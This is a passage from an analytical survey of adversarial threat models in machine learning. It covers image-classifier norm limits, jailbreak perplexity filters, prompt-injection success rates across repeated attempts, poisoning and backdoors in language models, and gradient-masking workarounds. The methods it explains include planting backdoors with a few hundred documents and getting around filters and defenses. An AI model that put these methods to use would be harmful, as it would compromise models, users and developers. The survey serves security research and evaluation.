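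Fine-tuning is also only one thing a person with the weights can do. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that users who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal states with far fewer resources, so a safeguard that survives fine-tuning may still fail.

Anyone with the necessary skill and computing power can carry out a white-box attack on a model whose weights are public, so there is no reason to discount a successful one for assuming unrealistic access. A black-box defense result shows almost nothing about deliberate misuse of such a model, because the attacker can remove the filter or retrain the model. Developers seldom publish tests that account for these changes. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that they comprehensively evaluate their models with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss,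 whose developer reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

Weaker tests still have some use, because ordinary customers can accidentally damage a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data. Qi and colleagues count protection against that as progress.

### A hosted model that returns only text

Outsiders cannot run a white-box attack on a hosted model, so academic papers usually attack an open model instead. A successful attack shows that models of this kind have a weakness, but not that someone who sees only text could find the same weakness in the hosted model, unless the attack also works when the researchers try it there.

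The developer can run white-box tests on the hosted model itself. A successful attack would identify something to repair, though it might overstate the present danger. If a determined team with access to the weights failed, that would be strong evidence of safety, provided the team also tried methods that do not rely on gradients.

A black-box defense result applies more directly, but only if the test attacker had everything a real one would. Real attackers can practice on open models, so a test without transfer attacks is too easy on the defense. Suya and colleagues' drop from 2,317 queries to 117 shows how much transfer can help an attacker, at least for images. A test that gives the attacker the model's scores is too hard on the defense, so a defense that survives it deserves more confidence.

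Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through a paid service, and Qi and colleagues note that customers can remove safeguards this way too. A black-box test of only the chat window does not measure what those customers can do.

### A hosted model behind an undisclosed filter

The company may also screen requests with a filter that it has never described. In that case, a white-box attack on the model alone shows what the model would do if the request got through. It doesn't measure the attack's success rate against the whole service, because the change that fools the model may be what the filter detects, as happened with the gibberish in Jain and colleagues' tests.

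A white-box attack on the model and filter together is more informative. If it fails despite serious effort, the company has good evidence that the filter would still work if its details became public. If it succeeds, the filter may still be stopping most current attackers, but that protection depends at least partly on their not knowing how the system works.

A low success rate among attackers who don't know about a filter shows only that the filter stops such attackers for now. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives a reason not to rely on that for long. Its automated attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Model Armor, Google's proprietary filter, when it was used to protect Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker didn't need the filter's weights, but did receive its confidence score and verdict after each attempt. A service that returned the same refusal whether the filter or the model had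 blocked the request would reveal less, so the 90% figure may overstate the risk to such a service.

The company is best placed to settle the question, and *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends that companies give their human testers the details of every defense in the system. Outsiders usually have to trust the result because, as Zhang points out, companies have little incentive to publish how they protect their models.

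## Limits on how far an input may be changed

Papers on image classifiers often give the attacker full knowledge of the model but tightly limit how much the attacker may change the image. The usual rule caps the norm of d, the change added to an image x, at the budget ε. A norm combines the changes to each pixel value into a single length, and there are several norms. If d raises one pixel value by 3, lowers another by 4 and leaves the rest alone, its ℓ0 norm is 2, the number of values changed. Its ℓ1 norm is 7, the sum of the sizes of the changes, and its ℓ2 norm is 5, the straight-line distance √(3² + 4²). Its ℓ∞ norm is 4, the size of the largest single change.

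Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model f labels correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. For n images x with correct labels y,

robust accuracy = (1/n) × (number of images for which f(x + d) = y for every d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε).

Researchers can measure this only against the attacks they run, so a better attack can only lower the figure.

The common budget of 8/255 limits the ℓ∞ norm of the change. Image files store the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets each stored number move up or down by up to 8, so a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The attacker can change all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32-pixel image this way at once, but can't turn a single white pixel black, because that would move three values by 255. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, another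 common setting, would let the attacker move a single value by about 127, but all of them by only about 2 each.

### Where the rule came from

The norm limit began as a way to study a surprising fact about neural networks, not to model real attackers. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then adopted the norm limit as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solutions would carry over to other problems. This history comes from a paper by Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow.

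The rule is simple to state and saves a great deal of labeling. A picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat after a small enough change, so nobody has to relabel the altered images. The rule also suits gradient methods. The attacker's program computes which way to nudge each pixel, takes a step, and pulls back any pixel that has moved too far. Defenders can run the same calculation during training and teach the model the correct labels for freshly attacked images, a method called adversarial training. The rule also yields a single number for ranking models. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted well over fifty papers that followed essentially the same rules.

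RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of attacks on every model to separate real progress from overestimates. Its best-known table covers CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which means an attack can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. The best entry from 2018 has a robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) of 44.04%, the best from 2020 has 65.87%, and the leading model, from 2024, has 73.71%. The leading model gets 93.68% of unaltered images right. An ordinary model gets 94.78% of unaltered images right and none under attack.

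The table may lag behind research, since its newest entries date from 2024, though *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same model in first place. An attack tailored to the second-placed model cut its score from 75.28% to 73.10%, and some early defenses failed completely under attacks that stayed within the norm limit. Even the top model misclassifies about 26% of images under attack, including the 6% it misclassifies without one.

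### Who needs an invisible change?

Gilmer and colleagues object that the norm rule doesn't describe anyone who attacks real systems. They hold that research claiming to improve security should model what a real attacker could do. For each of their classes of permitted action, they looked for a product or service that someone would plausibly attack that way.

| What the attacker may submit | Settings that Gilmer and colleagues found |
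|---|---|
| An image with changes that no human could detect | None |
| Any altered version that keeps the content | Pirated broadcasts; compromising photographs posted to harass someone |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | Hidden commands to a voice assistant; disguises worn past face recognition and guards |
| Anything that carries the required payload | Spam; malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

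In several of these settings, attackers would benefit from making subtle changes because they might be able to use an attack for longer before anyone noticed. But if a subtle change fails, they can make a more obvious one or start from a different picture. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that someone may still find a setting where the change must be invisible.

Their best-known example is the altered stop sign. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to run a stop sign could compute a subtle pattern to put on it, but this takes expertise, and the pattern may stop working in different light or from another angle. The attacker could also knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which requires no machine learning. Wind already blows signs down, so self-driving cars have to cope with missing ones anyway. The altered signs that researchers have tested physically were also far from subtle. This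 argument is convincing for an attacker who only wants a crash, but less so for one who needs the sign to go unrepaired for weeks.

Even where subtlety matters, norms measure it badly. Moving a picture one pixel to the left is hard to notice, but for most images it is a large change in any of these norms. Two altered pictures can also be the same ℓ2 distance from the original although one looks almost untouched and the other plainly damaged, so any ε large enough to allow the first also allows the second.

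Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether a defense against small changes helps with larger ones. They took the best defense then known for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It had withstood many attacks using ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. They left each digit and its immediate surroundings alone but changed the rest of the background freely. People could still read the digits, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which needed no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle. The median number of queries before the model made an error was six.

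A defense can help an attacker who makes no changes. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary pictures and hopes for a mistake. Many defenses cause more such mistakes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench get 93.65% of unaltered images right on average, compared with 99.50% for the best ordinary model. They therefore make nearly thirteen times as many errors. Some of the gap comes from the ordinary model's better network design, not from the defenses. Across nearly all the defended models in the table, accuracy averages 12 percentage points below the best ordinary model but 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

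Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much this matters. In his view, security depends less on how many errors exist than on whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. He would choose between models by estimating how often attackers will be present. If a share q of all inputs are attacks, then

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on unaltered images + q × robust accuracy.

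On RobustBench's figures, the leading defended model has higher overall accuracy than the table's ordinary model once attacks exceed about 1.5% of inputs, and higher than the best ordinary model once they exceed about 7%, assuming attacks on the best ordinary model always succeed. Defense therefore improves overall accuracy even when attacks are fairly rare, but only if attackers stay within the 8/255 limit.

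### A minimal test

Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm rule is highly limited and doesn't match real threats perfectly. They defend it as a minimal test, arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. This follows from the rule about stronger and weaker attackers if the realistic attacker can also make the small changes and knows enough about the model to find them. But someone who wears a disguise in front of a camera can't control individual pixels, so the conclusion doesn't follow for them.

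Passing the test is less informative if researchers train models specifically to pass it. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of change, including color shifts and small movements of pixels, each at 20 strengths. It compared each model's accuracy under each attack with that of a small network trained against that attack. Averaged over all 180 attacks, the best model reached about 68% of the specialist networks' accuracy. When the paper scored each model only on its worst attack, the best reached about 3%, and every model did worse than random guessing.

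Training against small changes helps with some other kinds too, since a model trained only on ℓ2 changes came second on the average score. But the worst-case score is more relevant to an attacker who can try several methods. Findings from tests under a single norm may not apply to other kinds of change. Larger networks tend to do better under a single norm, but Dai and colleagues found that smaller ones often did better across many kinds of change.

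*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no limit on how far an input could be changed. Defenders would submit a model that labels an image as a bird or a bicycle, or abstains. Attackers would get the model's weights and code and could submit any image, as long as every human judge agreed that it clearly showed a bird or clearly showed a bicycle. A single confident mistake would break the defense. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the rules required them to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary images correctly. The first defense to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

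The proposal also shows why the norm rule is convenient. People have to inspect every image in such a contest, so Brown and colleagues limited each team to ten attacks a day. They also needed a task on which people reliably agree, which is very different from moderating photographs on a social network.

### Malware that must still run

A malware author needs the altered file to keep working but has little reason to care how much of it changed. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues that norm limits make sense mostly in computer vision, and that even real-world vision systems face different constraints.

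Many malware detectors first convert a program into a list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains. Researchers can attack the list directly and cap the number of features they alter. A real attacker has to produce a program, and there is usually no way to work backward from an altered list to a program that runs. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore ask four questions of any such attack:

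- Which changes can the attacker make automatically? They may be able to add code but not remove it, for example.
- Does the program still do its job, as judged by automated tests?
- Would it look plausible to a person who inspected it?
- Would the changes survive routine processing, such as the removal of code that never runs?

A cap on the number of altered features misrepresents what an attacker can do. Adding one piece of code often adds other features too, so a cap that lets any feature change independently is too generous. Attackers can also keep adding harmless code, which makes a limit of a few features too strict.

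Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that copies working code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. Using a collection of about 170,000 apps and assuming an attacker with perfect knowledge, they showed that the attack could evade DREBIN, a leading detector, within minutes per app on average. It could also evade Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that relies on many features so that attackers have to alter more of them. A test that capped the number of alterations would therefore have made Sec-SVM look safer than it was.

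Tests on feature lists are still useful. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the real program can exist only if one exists on the feature list, under the constraints that real programs impose on features. If a thorough search finds no attack on the feature list, that is good evidence that no attack on the real program exists. If the search does find one, someone still has to show that a working program can produce those features.

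*DroidBreaker* (2026) agrees that the malware must keep working but rejects the last two of the four requirements as strict conditions. It argues that no machine-learning malware detector yet performs the processing that earlier papers call trivial, and that nobody has tested the idea of plausibility empirically. If that is right, a test that imposes both requirements excludes attacks that would work today.

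### Limits on strange text

Changes to an input don't need to be invisible in a jailbreak, because the person typing the prompt wants the forbidden answer and doesn't mind if the prompt looks bizarre. Subtlety can matter more in a prompt injection, where the victim might read the same email as the assistant, but even then the victim has no original version to compare it with.

Without a shared limit, researchers compared jailbreaks that ranged from gibberish to ordinary persuasion. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, proposed a limit on how unusual the text may be. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They counted how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and forum posts. The probability that token b follows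 token a is then

P(b | a) = (count of a followed by b) / (count of a),

with a small correction for pairs that never occur. A stretch of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7).

Boreiko and colleagues allow the attacker to use a prompt only if its perplexity, measured in a window that slides along the text, stays below 38,276. They chose that threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. For comparison, if each pair of adjacent tokens had a probability of 1 in 1,000, the perplexity would be 1,000.

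A company can enforce a limit on perplexity because it can compute the perplexity of any prompt it receives. Enforcing a norm limit would require measuring the distance between an altered image and the original, which the company doesn't have.

Boreiko and colleagues tested five published jailbreak methods on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. PRS and GCG, the two methods that search for effective text by optimization, fell to about zero success under a limit on how odd a prompt may be. The researchers then adapted all five methods to search only within the limit. PRS, the strongest, succeeded 82% of the time on average, compared with 89% without the limit. Its success rate fell most on the small model Llama2-7b, from 82% to 63%. GCG fell from 28% to 24%. The three methods designed to write fluent text averaged 10 to 19% within the limit.

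A test of only the original methods would therefore have suggested that a perplexity filter stops the most dangerous attacks. For this reason, Boreiko and colleagues think that earlier work by Jain and colleagues gave a false sense of security. The adapted attacks in that work had little success against such filters.

A stricter limit stops more attacks but blocks more legitimate users. When Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold to reject about 5% of ordinary text, they had difficulty getting PRS above a 25% success rate on Llama2-7b in a smaller test with 50 requests. Even the looser threshold rejected 69% of requests translated into Finnish and 29% of those in German, compared with 0.3% in English, because the word counts came from a collection meant to be in English.

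The 82% figure is relevant to a service that runs a filter like this one. If a service has no filter, real attackers would not be bound by the limit, so the 89% that PRS achieved without the limit better indicates how these models would fare.

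## Limits on effort: attempts, computing, money and poisoned data

An attacker who may change an input only slightly, or only into ordinary-looking text, can still keep trying until something works. Threat models therefore also limit effort, and the unit used to measure it can determine whether an attack looks feasible. An attempt is one try at the attacker's real goal, whereas a count of queries may also include practice. Computing means how many times the attacker runs a model, or how many arithmetic operations the whole attack takes. Some papers measure effort in money or in hours of skilled work. For poisoning, the limit is the percentage of training data or the number of examples that the attacker controls.

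### One attempt and many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, so that earlier failures don't affect later chances. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 500. A developer who says that a model blocks 99% of attacks and a critic who says that a persistent attacker nearly always gets through may be describing the same model. The attempts can also be spread across many targets. Someone who emails a prompt injection to 500 people with AI assistants has made 500 attempts, and may need only one to work.

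Real attempts are seldom independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating a failed attack gains nothing. Targets also differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack never works on half of a model's tasks and works 2% of the time on the other half. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task now succeed with probability ½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), or 43%, and more attempts can never raise this above 50%. Putting the average rate into the formula therefore overstates the danger when targets vary, though it understates the danger when attackers learn from their failures. Defenders can also respond to repeated attempts, for instance by closing an account after several suspicious requests.

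Developers' own figures show how much this matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which used what it called very strong attacks. VentureBeat took figures for the next model, Opus 4.6, from the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests. The Opus 4.6 rates below apply to a system that works through a graphical interface, without added safeguards. The last column applies the formula to each model's single-attempt rate.

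| Model | Attempts | Published success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | – |
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts but far too pessimistic for 100, probably because some test cases are much harder to attack than others. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner example, because it ran the same prompts repeatedly with no attacker adjusting anything between tries. One backdoored model misbehaved in about 4% of single tries. If the tries had been independent, 73% of prompts would have triggered misbehavior at least once in 32 tries, but only 20% did.

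The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 is 13 times higher at 100 attempts than at one, so the single-attempt rate is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed, even without added safeguards. In the graphical interface, safeguards lowered the success rate at 200 attempts, but it was still 57.1%.

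AI companies also publish rates measured against different attackers. VentureBeat compares OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's card for a successor to Opus 4.7. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on one part of the product, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. If these scores are the share of attacks resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Anthropic reported that an attacker that rewrote its approach in response to the model succeeded in 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments before safeguards engaged. Readers can't tell from these figures which model is safer, because OpenAI's attacks were static and Anthropic's were adaptive. Google's card for Gemini 3 discusses prompt injection under mitigations but gives no rate. All three companies have since released newer models.

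A test can give the attacker many attempts and still report a rate per attempt. When Anthropic tested its browser extension, the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, but the published rate was the percentage of individual attacks that worked. If exactly one of the 100 attacks worked in each environment, that rate would be 1%, even though the attacker had succeeded in every environment.

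In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li measured how much an attacker gains by adapting. In 21 test scenarios, one language model attacked another for up to 15 rounds, reading the replies and changing tactics. Depending on the model under attack, 0 to 1% of attacks succeeded in the first round and 8.3 to 19.0% succeeded within 15 rounds. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would succeed at least once 14% of the time, so the highest rate exceeds what repetition alone would predict. The defending model had no memory of earlier rounds, which favored the attacker.

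Averages across scenarios also hide weak points that an attacker could choose to exploit. In these tests, attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%). In one scenario, though, they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 60% figure runs from 36% to 80%.

### Whether a defense can be broken, and what breaking it costs

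Papers often don't clearly separate the question of whether any attack can defeat a defense from the question of how much effort a successful attack takes. *The Attacker Moves Second* separates them and addresses only the first.

The case for assuming that attackers have unlimited computing is that attacks are hard to find. When an attack that uses little computing fails, the defense may be sound, or the researchers may have stopped too early. Boreiko and colleagues used simple word counts to limit odd text, partly because these take almost no computing to check. If they had used a large language model instead, attackers would have had to run it on every candidate prompt, and a low success rate might have reflected the difficulty of the search more than the robustness of the defense. Jain and colleagues, in their 2023 tests of language-model defenses, point to an image defense that nobody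 had yet broken, although two analyses hinted that attacking it merely took too much computing. Such protection may disappear when someone finds a faster method.

An attack may also need to be found only once. If one prompt works against every copy of a model, its finder can publish it, and others can use it without repeating the search. It is therefore sensible to assume that attackers have a large budget when attacks are easy to share and a single success would do great harm.

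Jain and colleagues nevertheless argue for limiting the attacker's computing, measured by the number of times the attacker runs a model. The leading automated jailbreak of 2023 needed 100,000 to a million times as much computing as a typical attack on an image classifier. Their tests allowed 513,000 model runs. When attacks need this much computing, they reason, a defense that greatly increases the computing required is worth having even if it can't stop every attack. Researchers also have to set some limit, because they can't simulate an unlimited attacker.

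Counting model runs gives a run of a small model the same weight as a run of a huge one. Boreiko and colleagues instead count arithmetic operations, which allows fairer comparisons between attacks that use different models and hardware. In their tests, the attack with the highest success rate, PRS, was also among those that needed the least computation. A modest limit on computing would have excluded some weaker attacks but still allowed PRS.

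Costs become useful for a decision when they include the chance of failure. If each attempt costs c and independent attempts succeed with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. Let F be the cost of developing the attack and N the number of successes the attacker gets from it. Then

average cost per success = F/N + c/p.

A hypothetical attack costs $10,000 to develop and 10 cents per attempt, and it succeeds 1% of the time. A single success costs $10,010 on average, but 10,000 successes cost about $11 each. A defense that cuts the success rate to 0.1% raises the cost at that volume from $11 to $101 per success. That would put a spammer out of business but would not deter someone who needs only one success to steal a valuable trade secret. The same attack can therefore be a serious threat to one company and a negligible one to another.

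Anyone who estimates the cost of breaking a real product also has to show that the attack worked. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's model Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. If Anthropic is right, the researcher's effort is weak evidence of what it costs to get dangerous help from the model.

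### Poisoned data: a percentage or a number?

Papers on poisoning have usually stated the amount of data an attacker can poison as a percentage of the training data. One influential study of language models assumed 0.1%. Assuming that an attacker needs a fixed percentage makes larger models seem safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more poisoned text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing efficiently. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, got either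 half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training text, the attack would take about 7,000 documents of the same length for the smaller model and about 155,000 for the larger. Assuming a fixed percentage therefore made large models look much safer from this attack than they were.

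Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. They suggest that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of the poisoned data. Clean data may also do little to correct a backdoor because the trigger rarely appears in it.

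The figure of 250 is not a universal threshold. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. Hu and colleagues did test whether backdoors survive later training, by poisoning only the pretraining data and then turning the models into agents that operate a computer's command line. Their backdoor had a harder goal, as it was meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

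Poisoning 0.1% of the text was very effective when the trigger was a kind of file path that might occur in a user's own request. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command in 50.9% of single tries, and at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts. But 250 poisoned documents had no effect at any of the three model sizes. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rarer trigger, the largest agent ran the command in 0.07% of single tries, and at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues trained only one model for each of these smaller doses, so the exact rates are uncertain.

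Even document counts are hard to compare across papers, because the documents differ in length. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, while the rates reported by Hu and colleagues imply about 200 tokens per document. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents therefore contained slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues' 250. Their weak result probably has more to do with the harder goal and the later training than with the amount of poison.

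### The price of planting it

An attacker also has to get the poisoned examples into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates the cost of doing this for image collections that list web addresses and leave users to download the pictures themselves. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images.

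The $60 buys whichever images are cheapest, which may not suit the attacker's purpose. To test the effect of poisoning, Carlini and colleagues looked for images with useful captions on domains costing $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 of these images, or 0.00025% of the collection, in their own copy of the data. A model trained on that copy gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. When the goal was to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. Six of the ten datasets later adopted the integrity checks they recommended.

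Language models learn from a much wider range of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that text posted in public comments would reach a training set. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of sampled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to clean their data. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13%.

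At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents, though only about 6,500 of those pages would have a comment section to post in. But the planted texts averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents behind the figure of 250, so an attacker relying on comments might need many more than 250. The estimate shows that attackers can use comments to plant poisoned data, but it can't reliably show how much effort a working backdoor would take.

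Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favored one company over a rival. After further training on clean conversations, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their backdoor grew stronger with model size. Whether larger models are more exposed therefore seems to depend on what the attacker wants.

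### When the percentage does matter

In federated learning, many phones or organizations train a shared model without handing over their data. Each participant computes an update to the model, and a central server combines the updates, often by simple averaging. An attacker who controls a few participants has only a small weight in the average, so the share of participants the attacker controls is a natural measure of the attacker's strength. Much of this literature assumes an unrealistically large share.

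*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) found that papers on attacks meant to lower a model's general accuracy typically assumed that the attacker controlled 20 to 50% of participants. Google's keyboard app Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. The paper puts the realistic maximum at 0.1% for attackers who can only alter the data on a device, and at 0.01% for those who break into the device and rewrite its updates. At about $25 for a suitable phone, buying enough phones to match 0.01% of Gboard's installations would cost $2.5 million, compared with more than $6 billion for 25%.

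They then attacked models for three tasks, with a server that used plain averaging and no defense.

| Task | Accuracy without attack | 0.1% of participants with altered data | 0.01% of participants with rewritten updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

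Earlier papers had claimed that a single malicious participant could keep such a system from learning at all. That did not happen here, but Shejwalkar and colleagues are too generous when they call undefended averaging highly robust, because a company that knew what accuracy to expect would notice the loss of ten percentage points. Their conclusion is stronger for systems with simple defenses, such as a cap on the size of each update, where attackers who controlled 1% of participants usually lowered accuracy by less than one point.

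The realistic shares of compromised phones come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs such a system. The estimates also depend on the assumption that the operator can keep out fake accounts. Even if the true shares were ten times higher, they would be far below those in the earlier papers. The results do not cover backdoors, which leave general accuracy unchanged.

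Percentages also matter for language models when the attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text containing different shares of corrupted data and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. With ε as the poisoned share and Δ as the relative worsening, the results roughly followed

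Δ ≈ C × εᵃ,

where C and a are constants fitted to the data. Under standard smoothness assumptions, the paper proves, a should generally be 2, so that halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The fitted values were not whole numbers, and they shifted with model size and the length of training. A small, fixed number of documents would do less and less of this kind of damage as the training set grew.

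Some hidden behaviors also depend on the share of training examples that are poisoned. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used fine-tuning examples that looked harmless to make a model favor a chosen subject. With the poisoned share fixed at 40%, doubling the number of poisoned examples from 2,000 to 4,000 made no difference. Souly and colleagues found the reverse when they fine-tuned models to have a backdoor.

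In another experiment, adding clean data made poisoned data more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model answer in German when a prompt contains a particular name. In one model, the rate of German answers rose from 0% with no clean data to 98.7% with the largest amount. When the total number of examples stayed fixed, the rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the data poisoned and fell to 0% when all of it was poisoned. A much larger set of 100,000 poisoned examples worked without clean data, reaching 74% in one run. A developer who tested a small batch of suspicious examples by training on them alone could therefore conclude that they were harmless, then introduce the backdoor by mixing them with clean data.

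## Adaptive attacks and the image defenses that failed them

Extra attempts and computing power help an attacker little if the method doesn't suit the defense. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues defined an adaptive attack as one that is constructed after the defense has been completely specified, using knowledge of how the defense works and limited only by the threat model. Carlini and colleagues added in their 2019 guidelines that the attack must be designed to disprove the defense's claims. If the defender later changes the defense, an adaptive attack must account for the change.

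Running many known attacks is not the same as adapting an attack to the defense, because researchers designed the known attacks before the defense existed. Combining them is still useful. Suppose one attack fools a model on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, but choosing the better attack for each image leaves 0%. But a defense could block both attacks in a way that an attacker who studied the defense would quickly find and get around.

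White-box access doesn't make an attack adaptive, because an attacker with all of a model's weights can still run a standard attack unchanged. Attackers who can only send queries can still adapt by designing those queries around a known filter. A larger budget allows bigger changes to the input or a longer search, but this doesn't help if the search is going in the wrong direction. An adaptive attack can also be weak, so a paper that reports trying one may still overstate its defense's strength.

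### How a defense hides the gradient

An imaginary classifier takes a single number x between 0 and 1 as input. Its score for the wrong label is also x, and it makes an error when that score reaches 0.6. The attacker starts at x = 0.55 and may move x by at most 0.1. The score has a slope of 1, so an attack that follows the slope raises x in small steps and soon reaches 0.6.

The defender now rounds x down to one decimal place before classifying it. The score becomes a staircase, equal to 0.5 for every x from 0.5 up to 0.6, where it jumps to 0.6. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so the attack, starting at x = 0.55, never changes x. The defense would look perfect in a test using this attack, but every x from 0.6 to 0.65 still causes an error, as it did before the rounding.

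An attacker can get around this in several ways. One is to run the real defense to get the score, but compute the slope as if the rounding did nothing. The slope is then 1 again, and three steps of 0.02 take x to 0.61. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation, and it works with any smooth function that approximates the part of the defense that has no useful gradient. Another way is to skip gradients and compare the scores at two separated points. The score is 0.5 at x = 0.5 and 0.6 at x = 0.6, so the attacker can tell that increasing x helps.

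Some defenses hide the gradient with randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount before classifying it. The gradient from one run may then be misleading for the next, so the attacker follows the average gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation. Gradients can also shrink to nothing or grow uncontrollably when a defense passes an image through a long chain of calculations, and a smooth stand-in for that chain can help the attacker there too.

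### Ten detectors and nine conference papers

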